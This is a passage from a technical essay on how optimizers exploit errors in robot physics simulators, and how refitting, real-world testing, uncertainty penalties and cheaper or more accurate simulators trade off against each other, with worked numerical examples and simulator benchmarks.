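2. From time to time, the team runs one of them on the real robot and measures the disparity between its real and simulated behaviour.
3. A statistical model learns from these trials to predict the disparity of controllers that nobody has tested, based on a description of how they behave.
4. The optimizer then selects for a high simulated score and a low predicted disparity, treated as two separate goals.

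With two goals, there is usually no single best candidate, so the optimizer keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. Suppose gait A covers 20 metres in simulation with a predicted disparity of 12, gait B covers 14 metres with a disparity of 1, and gait C covers 12 metres with a disparity of 3. The optimizer discards C because B is better on both. It keeps A and B, and the team can choose B, whereas an optimizer that maximized only distance would have returned A.

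Koos and colleagues report that this produced efficient gaits that transferred well to a real four-legged robot with eight joints, and that it needed only a few trials on the robot. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the idea to a small humanoid in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, and *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used it to collect many different walking gaits in one run.

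The small number of trials matters because trials on real robots are slow. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) cites a grasping project by Levine and colleagues that needed about 800,000 real grasps, which took two months to collect with 6 to 14 robots running in parallel.

The optimizer can still move to new exploits under this approach, but testing can expose each one. When the team runs an exploit on the real robot, the disparity is large, and the model lowers the score of every candidate that behaves similarly. The optimizer may then shift to an exploit unlike any candidate tested so far, and the model will lack the data to penalize it until the team tests that one too.

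Each real trial therefore works rather like a patch, except that it changes the selection instead of the simulated physics. Fifteen trials can expose at most 15 unrelated exploits, which might be plenty for a simulator with one large fault but far too few for one with a thousand small ones.

If engineers already know where a simulator fails, they can skip the learning and end a simulated trial as soon as the candidate enters a doubtful state. This would suit a tokamak, a reactor that uses magnets to hold hot plasma in a ring. Dharna and colleagues cite Degrave and colleagues (2022) for using reinforcement learning to control plasma in fusion reactors, and describe such control as safety-critical. Engineers would therefore not want to discover the simulator's errors by testing risky plasma states in a real reactor.

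Suppose a controller earns one point for each millisecond that it holds the plasma in shape, up to 1,000. If the trial ends when the plasma reaches a state that the simulator models badly, a controller that drifts there after 200 milliseconds earns at most 200 points, no matter how many it would have earned in the simulator over the remaining 800. But ending trials this way protects only against errors that the engineers have already located.

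### Good designs that these methods throw away

Jakobi acknowledges that a minimal simulation prevents evolution from using any real effect that nobody thought to model. For example, a real robot's legs might bend and spring back in a way that saves energy. If the simulator treats the legs as rigid, or varies their springiness at random instead of modeling it accurately, evolution won't favor gaits that rely on it.

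The transferability approach is especially likely to lose fast, dynamic gaits. Koos and colleagues cite the most dynamic phenomena as an example of what simulators get wrong. Suppose a slow walk reaches 1.0 metre per second in simulation and 0.95 on the real robot, while a bounding gait reaches 2.5 in simulation and 1.8 in reality. The bounding gait is nearly twice as fast on the real robot, but its disparity is 14 times as large. The selection in step 4 keeps both gaits, but the team would discard the bounding gait if it then insisted on a small disparity. Choosing by predicted real speed would keep the bounding gait if the predictions were good enough.

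If the disparity measure ignores direction, the approach would also penalize gaits that run faster in reality than in simulation. A gait that runs at 1.5 metres per second in simulation and 2.2 in reality has the same disparity as the bounding gait.

It is hard to say how much these methods lose in practice, because nobody builds the rejected designs. Restricting the controller itself creates a similar problem. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe a robot that learned to gain control of a ball in only 672 trials because its controller had just four adjustable settings. They note that such a restriction leaves no estimate of how much better a less limited controller might have done.

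Adding accuracy is worth the effort when the task depends on physics that the simulator gets wrong. Jakobi's Khepera could ignore the wall behind it, so a better model of the junction would have been wasted effort. A hopping robot's motion, however, depends on how much the floor bounces. Randomizing the bounce might produce a robot that hops cautiously on any floor, and avoiding doubtful impacts might stop it from hopping at all. To find the fastest hop for a particular floor, someone would have to measure its bounce and put the result in the simulator.

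## Can a simulator be corrected where the optimizer exploits it?

Measuring a floor's bounce helps only if someone knows beforehand that the bounce matters. An optimizer can supply that knowledge, because its winning designs tend to rely on the errors that most need correcting. Engineers can therefore use the winners to improve the simulator in a loop:

1. Optimize a controller in the current simulator.
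2. Run the winner on the real system and record its motion.
3. Refit the simulator to all the recordings made so far.
4. Repeat until the winner does about as well in reality as in simulation.

The loop corrects the simulator by fitting it automatically, so nobody has to decide, as they would when patching, whether a bad result was an exploit or an ordinary error. The transferability approach also tests the best solutions from simulation on a real robot, but it doesn't change the simulator's physics.

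### Why the recordings must come from the winners

Control engineers call the third step system identification. In the textbook version, they do it once, before designing a controller, using recordings of an expert or of deliberately varied commands. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a simulator fitted this way can match its recordings closely and still produce bad controllers.

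Suppose a certain motion takes up 1 step in 10,000 of the recordings, and the simulator makes it look much cheaper than it is. The average error barely changes, so the fit looks good. The optimizer may then find a controller that spends half its time in that motion, which is 5,000 times its share of the recordings. Ross and Bagnell write c(π) for the largest such ratio between a controller π and the data. For a simulator fitted once, they prove that

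J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_opt + ½·[c(π̂) + c(π′)]·H·ε.

J is a controller's real cost, so lower is better. π̂ is the winner, and π′ is any controller we compare it with. ε_opt is how far π̂ falls short of π′ in the simulator, ε is the average prediction error on the recordings, and H is a constant that grows with how far ahead costs count. c(π̂) is the troublesome term because nobody knows which controller will win before fitting the simulator, and the ratio has no upper limit.

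Their loop removes that term. In each round, half of the new data comes from running the latest winner and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations. A motion that fills half of the winner's time therefore makes up at least a quarter of that round's data, and the fit can no longer ignore it. The bound becomes

J(best) ≤ J(π′) + ε_opt + c(π′)·H·ε,

where "best" is the best controller from any round, and ε_opt and ε are now averages over the rounds. The remaining ratio, c(π′), is small if the exploration covers the places a good controller goes.

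This guarantee can hold even if the true physics isn't among the models that the fit can choose from, which earlier guarantees required. But some available model must predict the combined recordings well, the fitting method must approach that model's accuracy over many rounds, and the optimizer must nearly solve each simulated task. If no model fits the combined data, the loop may fail, although the poor fit would show that the simulator needs different equations. The guarantee is also loose because the constant H is so large. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 9,900 times the range of costs in a single step. The guarantee doesn't always cover the last controller, so a team may have to test controllers from many rounds on the real system to find the best.

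Ross and Bagnell tried the loop on a simulated helicopter that stood in for a real one. They fitted only linear models, which couldn't match the true physics. To learn hovering, the loop recorded 100 steps, about five seconds of flight, in each round. It ran for 50 rounds, or 100 when the controls had a delay that the models couldn't represent. It produced good controllers with all three sources of exploration they tried. With the same amount of data, fitting without recordings of the winning controllers worked with only one of the three sources in each version of the task.

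An older version of the loop used the expert's flights only in the first round, and it stopped improving too early. This was probably because recordings of a mediocre controller gradually outnumbered the expert's, so the simulator became accurate for flights like the mediocre controller's but stayed inaccurate for those of better controllers.

### From a self-modelling robot to a humanoid

In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) used a similar loop to help a four-legged robot recover from damage. The robot built a model of its own body from how its sensors responded to its motor commands. When damage changed its body, the robot revised the model and found another way to move.

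Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover couldn't perform hundreds of thousands of trials because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The team therefore programmed the robot to choose its test movements carefully and make as few as possible. A test movement is most useful when the plausible models predict different results. If the robot can't tell which front leg is broken, leaning to one side may settle the question, while crouching may not. The number of trials this saves depends on how many the robot would need without a model. A companion paper by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) says "at least hundreds" of real interactions, a much lower figure than hundreds of thousands.

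Fifteen years later, a team at Google made the refit more flexible. *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Tan, 2021) describes a hybrid simulator that keeps the usual physics equations but uses a neural network to change the friction and motor settings, which are normally fixed, as the robot's state changes. A simulated motor can then weaken at high speed, and a hard floor can behave like a mattress.

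A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded motion from simulated motion. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first network until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The team had little access to robots in 2020, so they used a second simulator as the target. With less than 10 minutes of recordings of failed attempts, they improved the original simulator enough to retrain a hopping robot and a four-legged one for a soft floor. For the four-legged robot, the method beat both domain randomization and further training directly on the target.

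The discriminator is only a limited adversary, because it compares motions already recorded and doesn't search for new controllers that would exploit the simulator. Jiang and Tan argue that the physics equations keep the simulator faithful to laws such as conservation of energy, but this protection is incomplete because the network controls the contact settings. If the network makes the floor 10% stiffer when a foot pushes off than when it lands, the floor returns 10% more energy than it absorbed. Training on the recordings would discourage this only in the motions they contain.

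Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, took the method to a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, which had to copy human motions such as kicks and jumps. They trained controllers in simulation, ran them on the robot and recorded what happened. Next they trained a correction Δ that alters each simulated motor command so that the simulated robot reproduces the recorded motion:

next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a)),

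where f is the original simulator, s the robot's state and a the command. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the simulated robot may jump when the real one can't. The correction then weakens the leg commands until the simulated jump fails too. Finally, they trained the controller further in the corrected simulator and ran it on the robot without the correction.

Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips. The motions overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection, so Gao and colleagues settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is hard to model. The average error in body position fell from 61 to 50 millimetres on a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres on a motion that was not in the recordings. The second result suggests that the ankle correction generalizes beyond the recorded motions. But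 the hardware comparison covered only two motions and did not include a rival method.

The ASAP paper compared its method with others, using a second simulator as the target. One rival method corrected the predicted states instead of the commands. Over one second, its error in the joints' positions relative to the body was slightly smaller than ASAP's, at 21.5 millimetres against 22.9, but its error in overall position was much larger. Controllers trained with it completed only 67% of the hard motions, while ASAP's completed all of them, so a close match to recordings did not guarantee a good controller.

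Collecting 43,000 samples instead of 4,300 reduced the retrained controller's error by only 0.65%. That fits Ross and Bagnell's argument, since more data from the same controllers provides little information about what a new controller will do. Recordings of the retrained controller might have helped more, but Gao and colleagues report only one round.

### Training against a policy that looks for errors

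In Ross and Bagnell's loop, the simulator improves wherever the latest winner happens to go. Dann and colleagues propose sending out a policy whose purpose is to find errors. They describe a game between two players:

min over simulators of [max over policies π of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)|],

where V is the total reward that a policy earns. The policy player looks for the largest gap between real and simulated reward, and the model player changes the simulator to shrink it. Because the gap has no sign, finding a good design that the simulator undersells counts as much as finding an exploit. If the model player could bring the largest gap close to zero, no policy in the game could be a serious exploit.

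Playing this game directly would require measuring the real value of a huge number of policies. Dann and colleagues therefore give the policy player a simpler reward, the simulator's prediction error at each real step. They prove that the largest gap is at most γL times the highest total error that any policy can collect, where γ is the discount factor and L limits how sharply value changes from one state to the next. Reducing that highest total error therefore lowers the upper bound on how much any policy can gain by exploiting the simulator.

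The paper calls the two problems formally equivalent, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, so a policy can cause large prediction errors that don't affect the score. The paper's example of irrelevant detail is a television playing static in the background, which a simulator can safely ignore. The policy player can then still earn reward from the static, and the search would waste real trials on it.

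Another of their guarantees requires that no policy visit a state more than κ times as often as that state appears in the training data. This ratio is of the same kind as Ross and Bagnell's c(π), and the policy player gathers data to keep it small. They also prove that the game converges if both players use learning methods with suitable long-run guarantees, but neural networks generally lack such guarantees.

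Dann and colleagues first tested prediction accuracy on five simulated control tasks, using initial data with too few examples of difficult states such as ground contact. Their method reduced the error in those states by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting. In the pendulum task, it reduced the error in difficult states from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error over all states from 0.055 to 0.076, so choosing by average error would have favored the ordinary fit. In these tests, the method could start the system in any state, which is rarely possible with a real robot.

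They then trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators for four tasks, with MuJoCo standing in for reality. Each method first collected a million steps from MuJoCo. Policies from the new method came close to the best possible score in all four tasks, while those from the ordinary method failed in three. The methods differed in both how they collected data and how they fitted the simulator, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of searching for errors.

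For a robot that acts 50 times a second, a million steps is about five and a half hours of continuous motion. With that much real data, a team could probably train a controller for tasks this simple directly on the robot. Running a policy that seeks out badly predicted motions on hardware would also cause many falls, and even ordinary data collection broke two of the G1s.

### Better predictions and worse walking

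Refitting can also make a working simulator worse. In November 2026, Singh completed an audit of the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator's developers had released a trained copy and 200 seconds of walking data recorded in simulation. Singh trained controllers in many versions of the learned simulator, using a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot in place of reality.

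Some of the results are clear cases of exploitation. Singh trained three simulators from scratch on the released recording, which has 10,000 steps and no falls. Controllers trained in them earned simulated scores of 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 in the released simulator, but fell in every MuJoCo episode. Falls ended at most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators because the networks, trained without any examples of falls, almost never predicted them. This is similar to the learned Doom simulator, where monsters stopped firing. The failing controllers' states and commands were also about seven times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' controller.

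Singh then tested refitting on the released simulator, which did produce walking controllers, by training it further on MuJoCo data by varying amounts. Singh tested 18 of the resulting copies, with two or three new controllers in each. All 18 predicted MuJoCo better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 gave failing controllers. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to make the simulator give failing controllers. The lack of falls in the released recording can't explain this result, because the copies learned from MuJoCo data, which in some runs included more than normal walking.

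Eight steps cover only 0.16 seconds, while the controllers trained on simulated runs of 100 steps, or two seconds. Over 100 steps, only 2 of the 18 copies were more accurate than the original. Most copies' loss of accuracy over that span is a plausible explanation, but the 100-step error did not reliably rank the simulators by how well their controllers walked (correlation 0.16, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.65).

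A better check was to run the developers' controller in each simulator and see how well it walked, which gave a correlation of 0.79. Singh warns that this may only measure how far a copy has drifted from the original. The check also requires a working controller, which a team with a new robot may not have.

The audit shows that a team needs to train and test new controllers after every refit, even when the predictions improve. It doesn't refute the refitting loop, because Singh didn't run the full loop. He refitted each copy before training the controllers that failed in it, and never did the second round that Ross and Bagnell's method includes, in which the copy is refitted on those controllers' motions.

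The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one independent researcher using an old laptop, and nobody else has reproduced it. It covers one simulated robot with one gait on flat ground, with no tests on a physical robot. Even the best controllers in the first round of tests fell in 31% to 45% of episodes, because the laptop limited how long they could train.

### Penalizing uncertainty

Teams can also discourage exploits before the next refit by penalizing the optimizer where a learned simulator is uncertain. They commonly estimate this uncertainty by training several networks on the same data and measuring their disagreement, u(s, a). The optimizer then maximizes r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a), where r is the ordinary reward and λ sets the penalty's strength. The follow-up to the Robotic World Model does this with five output networks.

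Singh found that disagreement among the five networks ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly understated the size of the errors. If the disagreement were a proper standard deviation, about 68% of real outcomes would fall within it, but only 4.6% did. The disagreement was too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 31 at 100, so no single increase in λ could correct it at both. One cause is that the networks share most of their parameters, so they also share errors, much as related physics engines do.

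An optimizer can also exploit the penalty. Suppose walking earns 1 point per step and the penalty takes away 1.2. The best plan is then to end the episode as soon as possible. Something like this happened in a simulator that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million MuJoCo steps, where the networks disagreed more than in the released one. Simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 as training went on. (Singh also found two mistakes in how that simulator was built, so a well-made one might have coped better with the same penalty.)

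Penalties also hinder the refitting loop, because they keep winning controllers close to the existing recordings, where there is least to learn. Dann and colleagues' policy player instead steers toward the states that the simulator predicts worst. A team could use the penalty for controllers it plans to deploy and drop it when gathering data, if its robot can withstand the experiments.

### Does the loop run out of exploits?

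The answer depends on whether correcting the simulator for one motion also corrects it for others. Suppose the real drag on a swimming robot is v², where v is its speed, but the simulator uses k·v. A team records the robot at speed 2, measures a drag of 4 and sets k to 2. At speed 4, the simulator now predicts a drag of 8, but the real drag is 16. Because the simulator underestimates the drag at higher speeds, the optimizer chooses speed 4.

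A least-squares fit to both recordings gives k = 3.6, which is nearly right at speed 4. But at speed 6 it predicts 21.6 instead of 36, so the next winner swims at speed 6. The exploit keeps moving to higher speeds until the motors reach their limit. If the formula had been k·v², the first recording would have given k = 1 and removed the exploit in one round.

A large neural network can fit far more shapes than k·v, but it can also make new errors between and beyond the recordings it was trained on. As with patches, the number of rounds depends on how many separate faults remain. The loop needs far fewer rounds if many of those faults share a cause, as they might in the G1's ankles.

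Ross and Bagnell's bound gives some reason for optimism. If one available model fits the data from every round, the average prediction error has to shrink towards that model's error, so the optimizer can't keep finding large new errors. The bound doesn't rule out an exploit in any particular round, and it doesn't cover a stronger optimizer introduced later. Ross and Bagnell's helicopter controllers improved and then levelled off, which looks more like the optimizer running out of exploits than finding new ones, but hovering with a linear model is a narrow test. A better test would repeat the same search after every refit and measure the gap between the winner's simulated and real performance each time.

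The number of rounds also depends on how much real data a team can afford.

| Work | What served as reality | Data collected | Rounds reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, hovering | A helicopter simulator | About 5 seconds per round | 50 or 100 |
| Jiang and Tan | A second simulator | Under 10 minutes | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | A real humanoid | 100 clips | 1 |
| Dann and colleagues, policy training | MuJoCo tasks | 1 million steps in total | Continuous updates |

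Only one of these projects used a real robot, and it stopped after one round. Ten rounds at the same rate would take 1,000 clips and might break 20 robots, although later rounds could be gentler because the retrained controller moved more smoothly. If each round takes that much data and hardware, a team can correct a few large errors, such as the one in the G1's ankles, but not a long series of small ones.

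## What does higher fidelity cost in breadth of search?

More accurate simulators also take more computing time, even for a team that works only in simulation. If a simulator takes 100 times as long per candidate, the optimizer can test only a hundredth as many candidates on a fixed budget. This lowers the best score only moderately, because that score rises slowly with the number of candidates. It reduces the chance of finding rare behaviours far more, since a small search may never produce them.

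### How the costs add up

Three rules cover most cases:

- Halving the time step doubles the work, because the program needs twice as many updates to cover the same simulated time.
- Halving the width of every element in a three-dimensional mesh gives eight times as many elements. An explicit simulation, which calculates each new state directly from the last, must also halve its time step, because it becomes unstable if a vibration can cross a whole element in one step. The work therefore grows about 16-fold.
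- Running several simulators costs the sum of their separate costs. Adding a fast engine to a slow one is nearly free, while adding a slow engine to a fast one can use up almost the entire budget.

Each of Cheney's runs tried about 30,000 soft robots. If the same robots were built from cubes half as wide, a run could try fewer than 1,900 in the same computing time.

A better integrator can greatly reduce the computation needed for higher accuracy. Cutting the error 100-fold takes about 100 times as many steps with Euler's rule, but only about 3.2 times as many with a fourth-order method, whose error shrinks with the fourth power of the time step as long as the forces change smoothly.

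### What a fixed budget buys

In the earlier bell-curve model, the winner's expected true value is m·σT²/√(σT² + σE²), where m depends on the number of candidates. Suppose a team has enough compute to test a million candidates in a rough simulator with σT = σE = 1, or 10,000 in one that needs 100 times as much compute per candidate. The smaller search lowers m from about 4.86 to 3.85.

The rough simulator's winner has an expected true value of 3.44. To match it, the higher-fidelity simulator must halve the error, since 3.85/√(1 + σE²) = 3.44 gives a σE of about 0.5. The team would still get a better forecast, because error would account for 0.88 points of the winning score instead of 3.44.

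How much a simulator must improve to make up for searching 10,000 candidates instead of a million depends on how accurate it already is. If its σE is 2, reducing that to 1.46 is enough. If its σE is below about 0.77, no improvement is enough, because choosing from a million candidates with the rough simulator gives a better winner than choosing from 10,000 with a perfect one.

The next table applies the cost rules to the same budget, assuming that each halving of the time step or element width also halves σE.

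| Refinement | Candidates | σE | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Time step halved once | 500,000 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Time step halved twice | 250,000 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| Time step halved three times | 125,000 | 0.125 | 4.4 |
| 3D mesh halved once | 62,500 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 3D mesh halved twice | 3,906 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 3D mesh halved three times | 244 | 0.125 | 2.8 |

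Halving the time step helps the first two times and then stops helping. Halving the mesh size helps only once, and by the third halving the team would have done better with the original mesh. The assumption also overstates the benefit of refinement, because smaller steps and elements don't correct a wrong friction coefficient or add a battery that was left out of the model.

Rare bugs change the comparison. With the earlier 10-point bug, the winner of a million-candidate search had a true value of only 1.3. With a simulator that had the same ordinary error but no bug, the winner of a 10,000-candidate search would have a true value of 3.4. However, the team could get most of that benefit without fixing the bug by stopping the search at 10,000 candidates, which gives a winner with a true value of 3.1.

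### Rare behaviours disappear first

Cutting the search from a million candidates to 10,000 lowers m by only about a fifth, but it makes rare behaviours much harder to find. If a useful behaviour appears in 1 candidate in 100,000, a million trials will almost certainly include it, about ten times on average, while 10,000 trials have a 9.5% chance of including it at all. If there are 1,000 separate behaviours this rare, the larger search will find practically all of them and the smaller one about 95.

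The same arithmetic applies to exploits. With a simulator 100 times slower, a laboratory would see an exploit this rare in only about one run in ten, even if the underlying bug remained. It could then wrongly conclude that the more accurate physics had removed the exploit.

Heavy computation per candidate is especially damaging to quality-diversity search, which collects many different good candidates instead of one best candidate. It typically divides behaviours into niches, such as gaits that use the legs in different proportions, and keeps the best candidate found in each. Suppose there are 10,000 niches and a random candidate is equally likely to fall into any of them. A million candidates put about 100 in each niche, and the one that scores highest in the rough simulator has an average true value of about 1.8. With only 10,000 candidates, 37% of the niches are empty and most of the others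 contain one or two. Even if a perfect simulator picked out the best candidate in each filled niche, their average true value would be about 0.3.

So a simulator that needs 100 times as much compute per trial can do equally well at finding a single winner but leave far too few trials to build a collection. Real quality-diversity algorithms need fewer trials than random sampling because they create new candidates from the ones they have kept, but they still have to fill and improve thousands of niches.

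### Fast engines and what they give up

In *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues rate nine engines. Three of them, MuJoCo, DART and Chrono, get a high rating for accuracy, but only Chrono of the three is listed as running on graphics processors (GPUs), which can simulate thousands of robots at once. MJX, PhysX and Genesis also run on GPUs, but get a medium rating for accuracy. These ratings are partly judgements from the literature, so measurements are more useful.

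In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven GPU simulators on the same consumer graphics card with a time step of 0.01 seconds. They measured speed with a robot arm making random movements and with a stack of 27 cubes falling to the floor. To measure accuracy, they rolled a real steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 2-centimetre wooden cubes 16 times, then compared the cubes' final positions with those in each simulator. The speeds below are totals across all copies running at once, using the most copies each simulator could handle.

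| Simulator | Steps per second, robot arm | Steps per second, falling cubes | Average position error after the collision (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11.1 million | 22,000 | 4.8 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3.5 million | 166,000 | 4.2 |
| MJX | 1.9 million | 5,300 | 4.0 |
| Isaac Lab | 1.9 million | 472,000 | 5.4 |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 74,000 | 2.5 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135,000 | 30 | 3.4 |
| Madrona | Not supported | 481,000 | 212 |

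Madrona simulated cubes the fastest but was by far the least accurate, because its friction hardly slowed the cubes and they slid away. ManiSkill and Isaac Lab both use PhysX, but ManiSkill had half of Isaac Lab's error and ran at about a sixth of its speed. The tradeoff between speed and accuracy was not consistent, though. MuJoCo Warp simulated the cubes about 30 times as fast as MJX with nearly the same error.

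Speed also depends heavily on how much contact a scene involves. Genesis was six times as fast as Isaac Lab with the arm but 21 times slower with the cubes. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and learned world models, repeats a claim that Genesis is 2.7 to 11.8 times as fast as Isaac Gym, an older Nvidia simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found no speed figure in Genesis's README. Even a correct figure for a robot moving its arm would be a poor guide to the speed of simulating a robot sorting cubes. Zhang's team tested no soft bodies or fluids, which usually need much more computation.

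Some GPU simulators also don't give repeatable results. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, simulation copies that started in identical states ended with their cubes 4 to 5 centimetres apart. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPUs adding numbers in varying order, which produces tiny rounding differences that collisions magnify. A candidate scored only once may therefore win partly by luck. But this noise might also spoil exploits that depend on perfectly repeatable timing, possibly including the bounces of Cheney's vibrating robots.

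Developers' own speed figures are hard to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* lists 150,000 steps per second for a simulated hand in Isaac Gym on one GPU, and over 900,000 for a hand-and-arm task in Isaac Lab on eight newer GPUs. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the developers' paper, counts learning time as well as simulation time in the second figure. Isaac Gym was running 16,384 hands at once, so each hand advanced only about nine steps per second. Such engines are fast because they run many simulations in parallel, so a search that had to try candidates one after another would gain much less from them.

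It can also be unclear what accuracy was lost to get a fast result. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that an experiment reported as Isaac Lab may have used either PhysX or MuJoCo Warp, which make different contact errors. The Isaac Lab paper doesn't give the physics time step or the number of solver iterations for any task.

*LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports 340,000 steps per second for a G1 humanoid in MJX, using very simple collision shapes. It also found that one MuJoCo Playground task allowed only eight contacts per robot to save computation. A G1 uses all eight just by standing, so the paper raised the limit to 16 for its benchmark. If an engine ignores contacts beyond its limit, an optimizer could find a sprawling posture in which some limbs pass through the floor.

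### When the accurate simulator is 600 times slower

Added detail can make simulators of human muscle much slower. *Converting Biomechanical Models from OpenSim to MuJoCo* (2020) compared the same muscle-driven model in OpenSim, a detailed biomechanical simulator, and in MuJoCo. Simulations averaged 15.5 seconds in OpenSim and 0.025 seconds in MuJoCo, which was about 600 times as fast. The simulated motions still diverged after the researchers tuned the converted model, but small corrections to the muscle activations made them almost identical.

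With the computing time for a million MuJoCo trials, a team could run about 1,700 in OpenSim. In the bell-curve model, even if those 1,700 trials had no simulator error, the winner would be worth 3.39 on average, slightly less than the 3.44 from a million trials at σE = 1, so the added accuracy wouldn't make up for the smaller number of trials.

Higher fidelity may still be worth a narrower search if the task depends on what the fast simulator leaves out. *Beyond Kinematics* (Ahmad, Borden and Tucker, 2026) compared MuJoCo with HyFyDy, a simulator with stretchy tendons and an error-controlled integrator that takes about 7,000 steps per simulated second. The MuJoCo model had tendons that don't stretch and took 1,000 steps per simulated second. Judged by joint angles, controllers in both simulators copied a person's walk about equally well. In the most closely matched comparison, simulated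 muscle activity correlated with the person's measured activity at 0.40 in HyFyDy and 0.16 in MuJoCo.

This test doesn't isolate the simulator's effect, though, because the HyFyDy controllers were penalized for muscle effort and the MuJoCo ones were not, and the models had 90 and 240 muscles respectively. Still, someone designing a leg brace to save muscular effort has more reason to worry about MuJoCo than someone scoring only walking speed.

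### The Learning to Run contests

In 2017 the machine-learning conference NIPS held a contest, Learning to Run, in which 442 teams trained a simulated person with 18 muscles to cross an obstacle course. The organizers report in *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) that their OpenSim environment was much slower than similar-looking MuJoCo ones because it modeled muscles and ground contact in detail and used high numerical precision. Some entrants lowered the precision to gain speed, but the simulation still took a lot of computation.

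OpenSim's slowness influenced how teams searched. Six of the nine top teams that described their methods used DDPG, a learning algorithm that needs fewer new trials because it reuses old ones. *OstrichRL* (2021), which built a muscle-driven ostrich in a different simulator, cites several contest entries as evidence that OpenSim was too slow for standard deep reinforcement learning, which often needs millions or billions of samples. The contest organizers thought it likely that nobody had found the best solution.

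Entrants lowered the simulation's accuracy again in the 2018 contest, where the simulated person had an artificial leg. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019), they trained at reduced accuracy early on and then fine-tuned their controllers at the contest's setting.

Lowering the simulator's accuracy gave only a modest gain in speed. In *Speed of training*, a forum thread about the 2019 contest, one entrant reported running about 9,000 training episodes a day on a desktop processor. At that rate, a million episodes would take nearly four months. Another entrant had raised the error tolerance 100-fold, from 0.00005 to 0.005, above which the simulator crashed, and called the gain noticeable but "nothing insane". This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic for high-order integrators, where accepting 100 times the error allows steps only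 about three times as long.

Simulation time also depended on what the simulated person was doing. In another thread, *Environment slowing down?*, an entrant's first 50,000 steps took about 4,000 seconds, but a later 50,000 took almost 10,000. Someone replying suggested that the integrator was taking smaller steps when a foot hit the ground hard or a joint bent too far. If so, the simulator ran slowest on violent movements, where numerical exploits are most likely. The smaller steps are good protection against those exploits, but they let a few useless candidates use up a large part of the computing budget.

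The contest's grading offered a second protection, because in 2017 entrants could send only muscle commands to the organizers' copy of the simulator and could not change its settings. A controller that exploited a loosened setting would probably have scored badly there. Kidziński and colleagues mention no such exploit.

Knowledge of human walking substituted for a wide search and greatly reduced the computation needed. In the 2018 contest, the top ten teams reported using between 100 and 130,000 processor-hours to train their best controllers. The team that used 100 started from recordings of human movement and came seventh, with 9,853 points to the winner's 9,981. Like Jakobi's walking simulator, this approach works only when people already know what good movement looks like.

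### Screening with a cheap simulator first

A team can also combine breadth and accuracy by scoring every candidate in a coarse simulator and rescoring only the best in an accurate one that takes more compute. Suppose the coarse simulator has σE = 1, the accurate one has σE = 0.5 and takes 100 times as much compute per trial, and their errors are independent. Scoring a million candidates in the coarse simulator and the top 1,000 in the accurate one takes as much compute as 1.1 million coarse trials. The final winner's true value is then about 4.4, compared with about 3.4 if all that compute goes to the coarse simulator and about 3.5 if it all goes to the accurate one. Scoring all million candidates in the accurate simulator would do about as well as this staged screening, but it would take roughly 90 times as much compute.

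However, the high-fidelity simulator tests only the candidates that score well enough in the low-fidelity one. To reach the top 1,000, a candidate needs a low-fidelity score of at least about 4.4. Ordinary error puts a design with a true value of 5 below that cutoff about 26% of the time. If the low-fidelity simulator also underrates all designs of that type by 3 points, perhaps because it ignores the spring in a robot's legs, the design passes less than 1% of the time.

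Exploits can also crowd out good designs. If a bug in the low-fidelity simulator gives 10 extra points to 1 candidate in 1,000, about 1,000 of the million candidates will get those points, and they will take nearly every place on the shortlist. Checking the shortlist in the high-fidelity simulator may correctly rule them all out, but that leaves almost no other candidates to choose from.

Training at low accuracy and then fine-tuning at high accuracy, as the contest entrants did, has a similar weakness. Fine-tuning can repair a gait that relied on low accuracy, but it starts from the gait that low-accuracy training produced and may never reach a very different one.

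A team can reduce these losses by rescoring some candidates throughout the search, or by reserving part of the shortlist for random picks from the candidates that the low-fidelity simulator ranked low. But if a million such candidates include ten good designs that the simulator underrated, 1,000 random picks have only a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

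## What do cheap simulators reveal that accurate ones would miss?

A team can miss a good design because a coarse simulator underrates it, but it can also miss good designs when using an accurate simulator that scores every candidate correctly. A discovery here means an unplanned behaviour or design that works in the system being simulated. A simulator too strict to allow box surfing would therefore not prevent a discovery, because no real agent can push itself along without touching the ground.

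A team can lose a discovery in three ways:

- **Narrow search.** Each trial takes so long that the optimizer never tries the design. Rare behaviours disappear first, as the earlier arithmetic showed.
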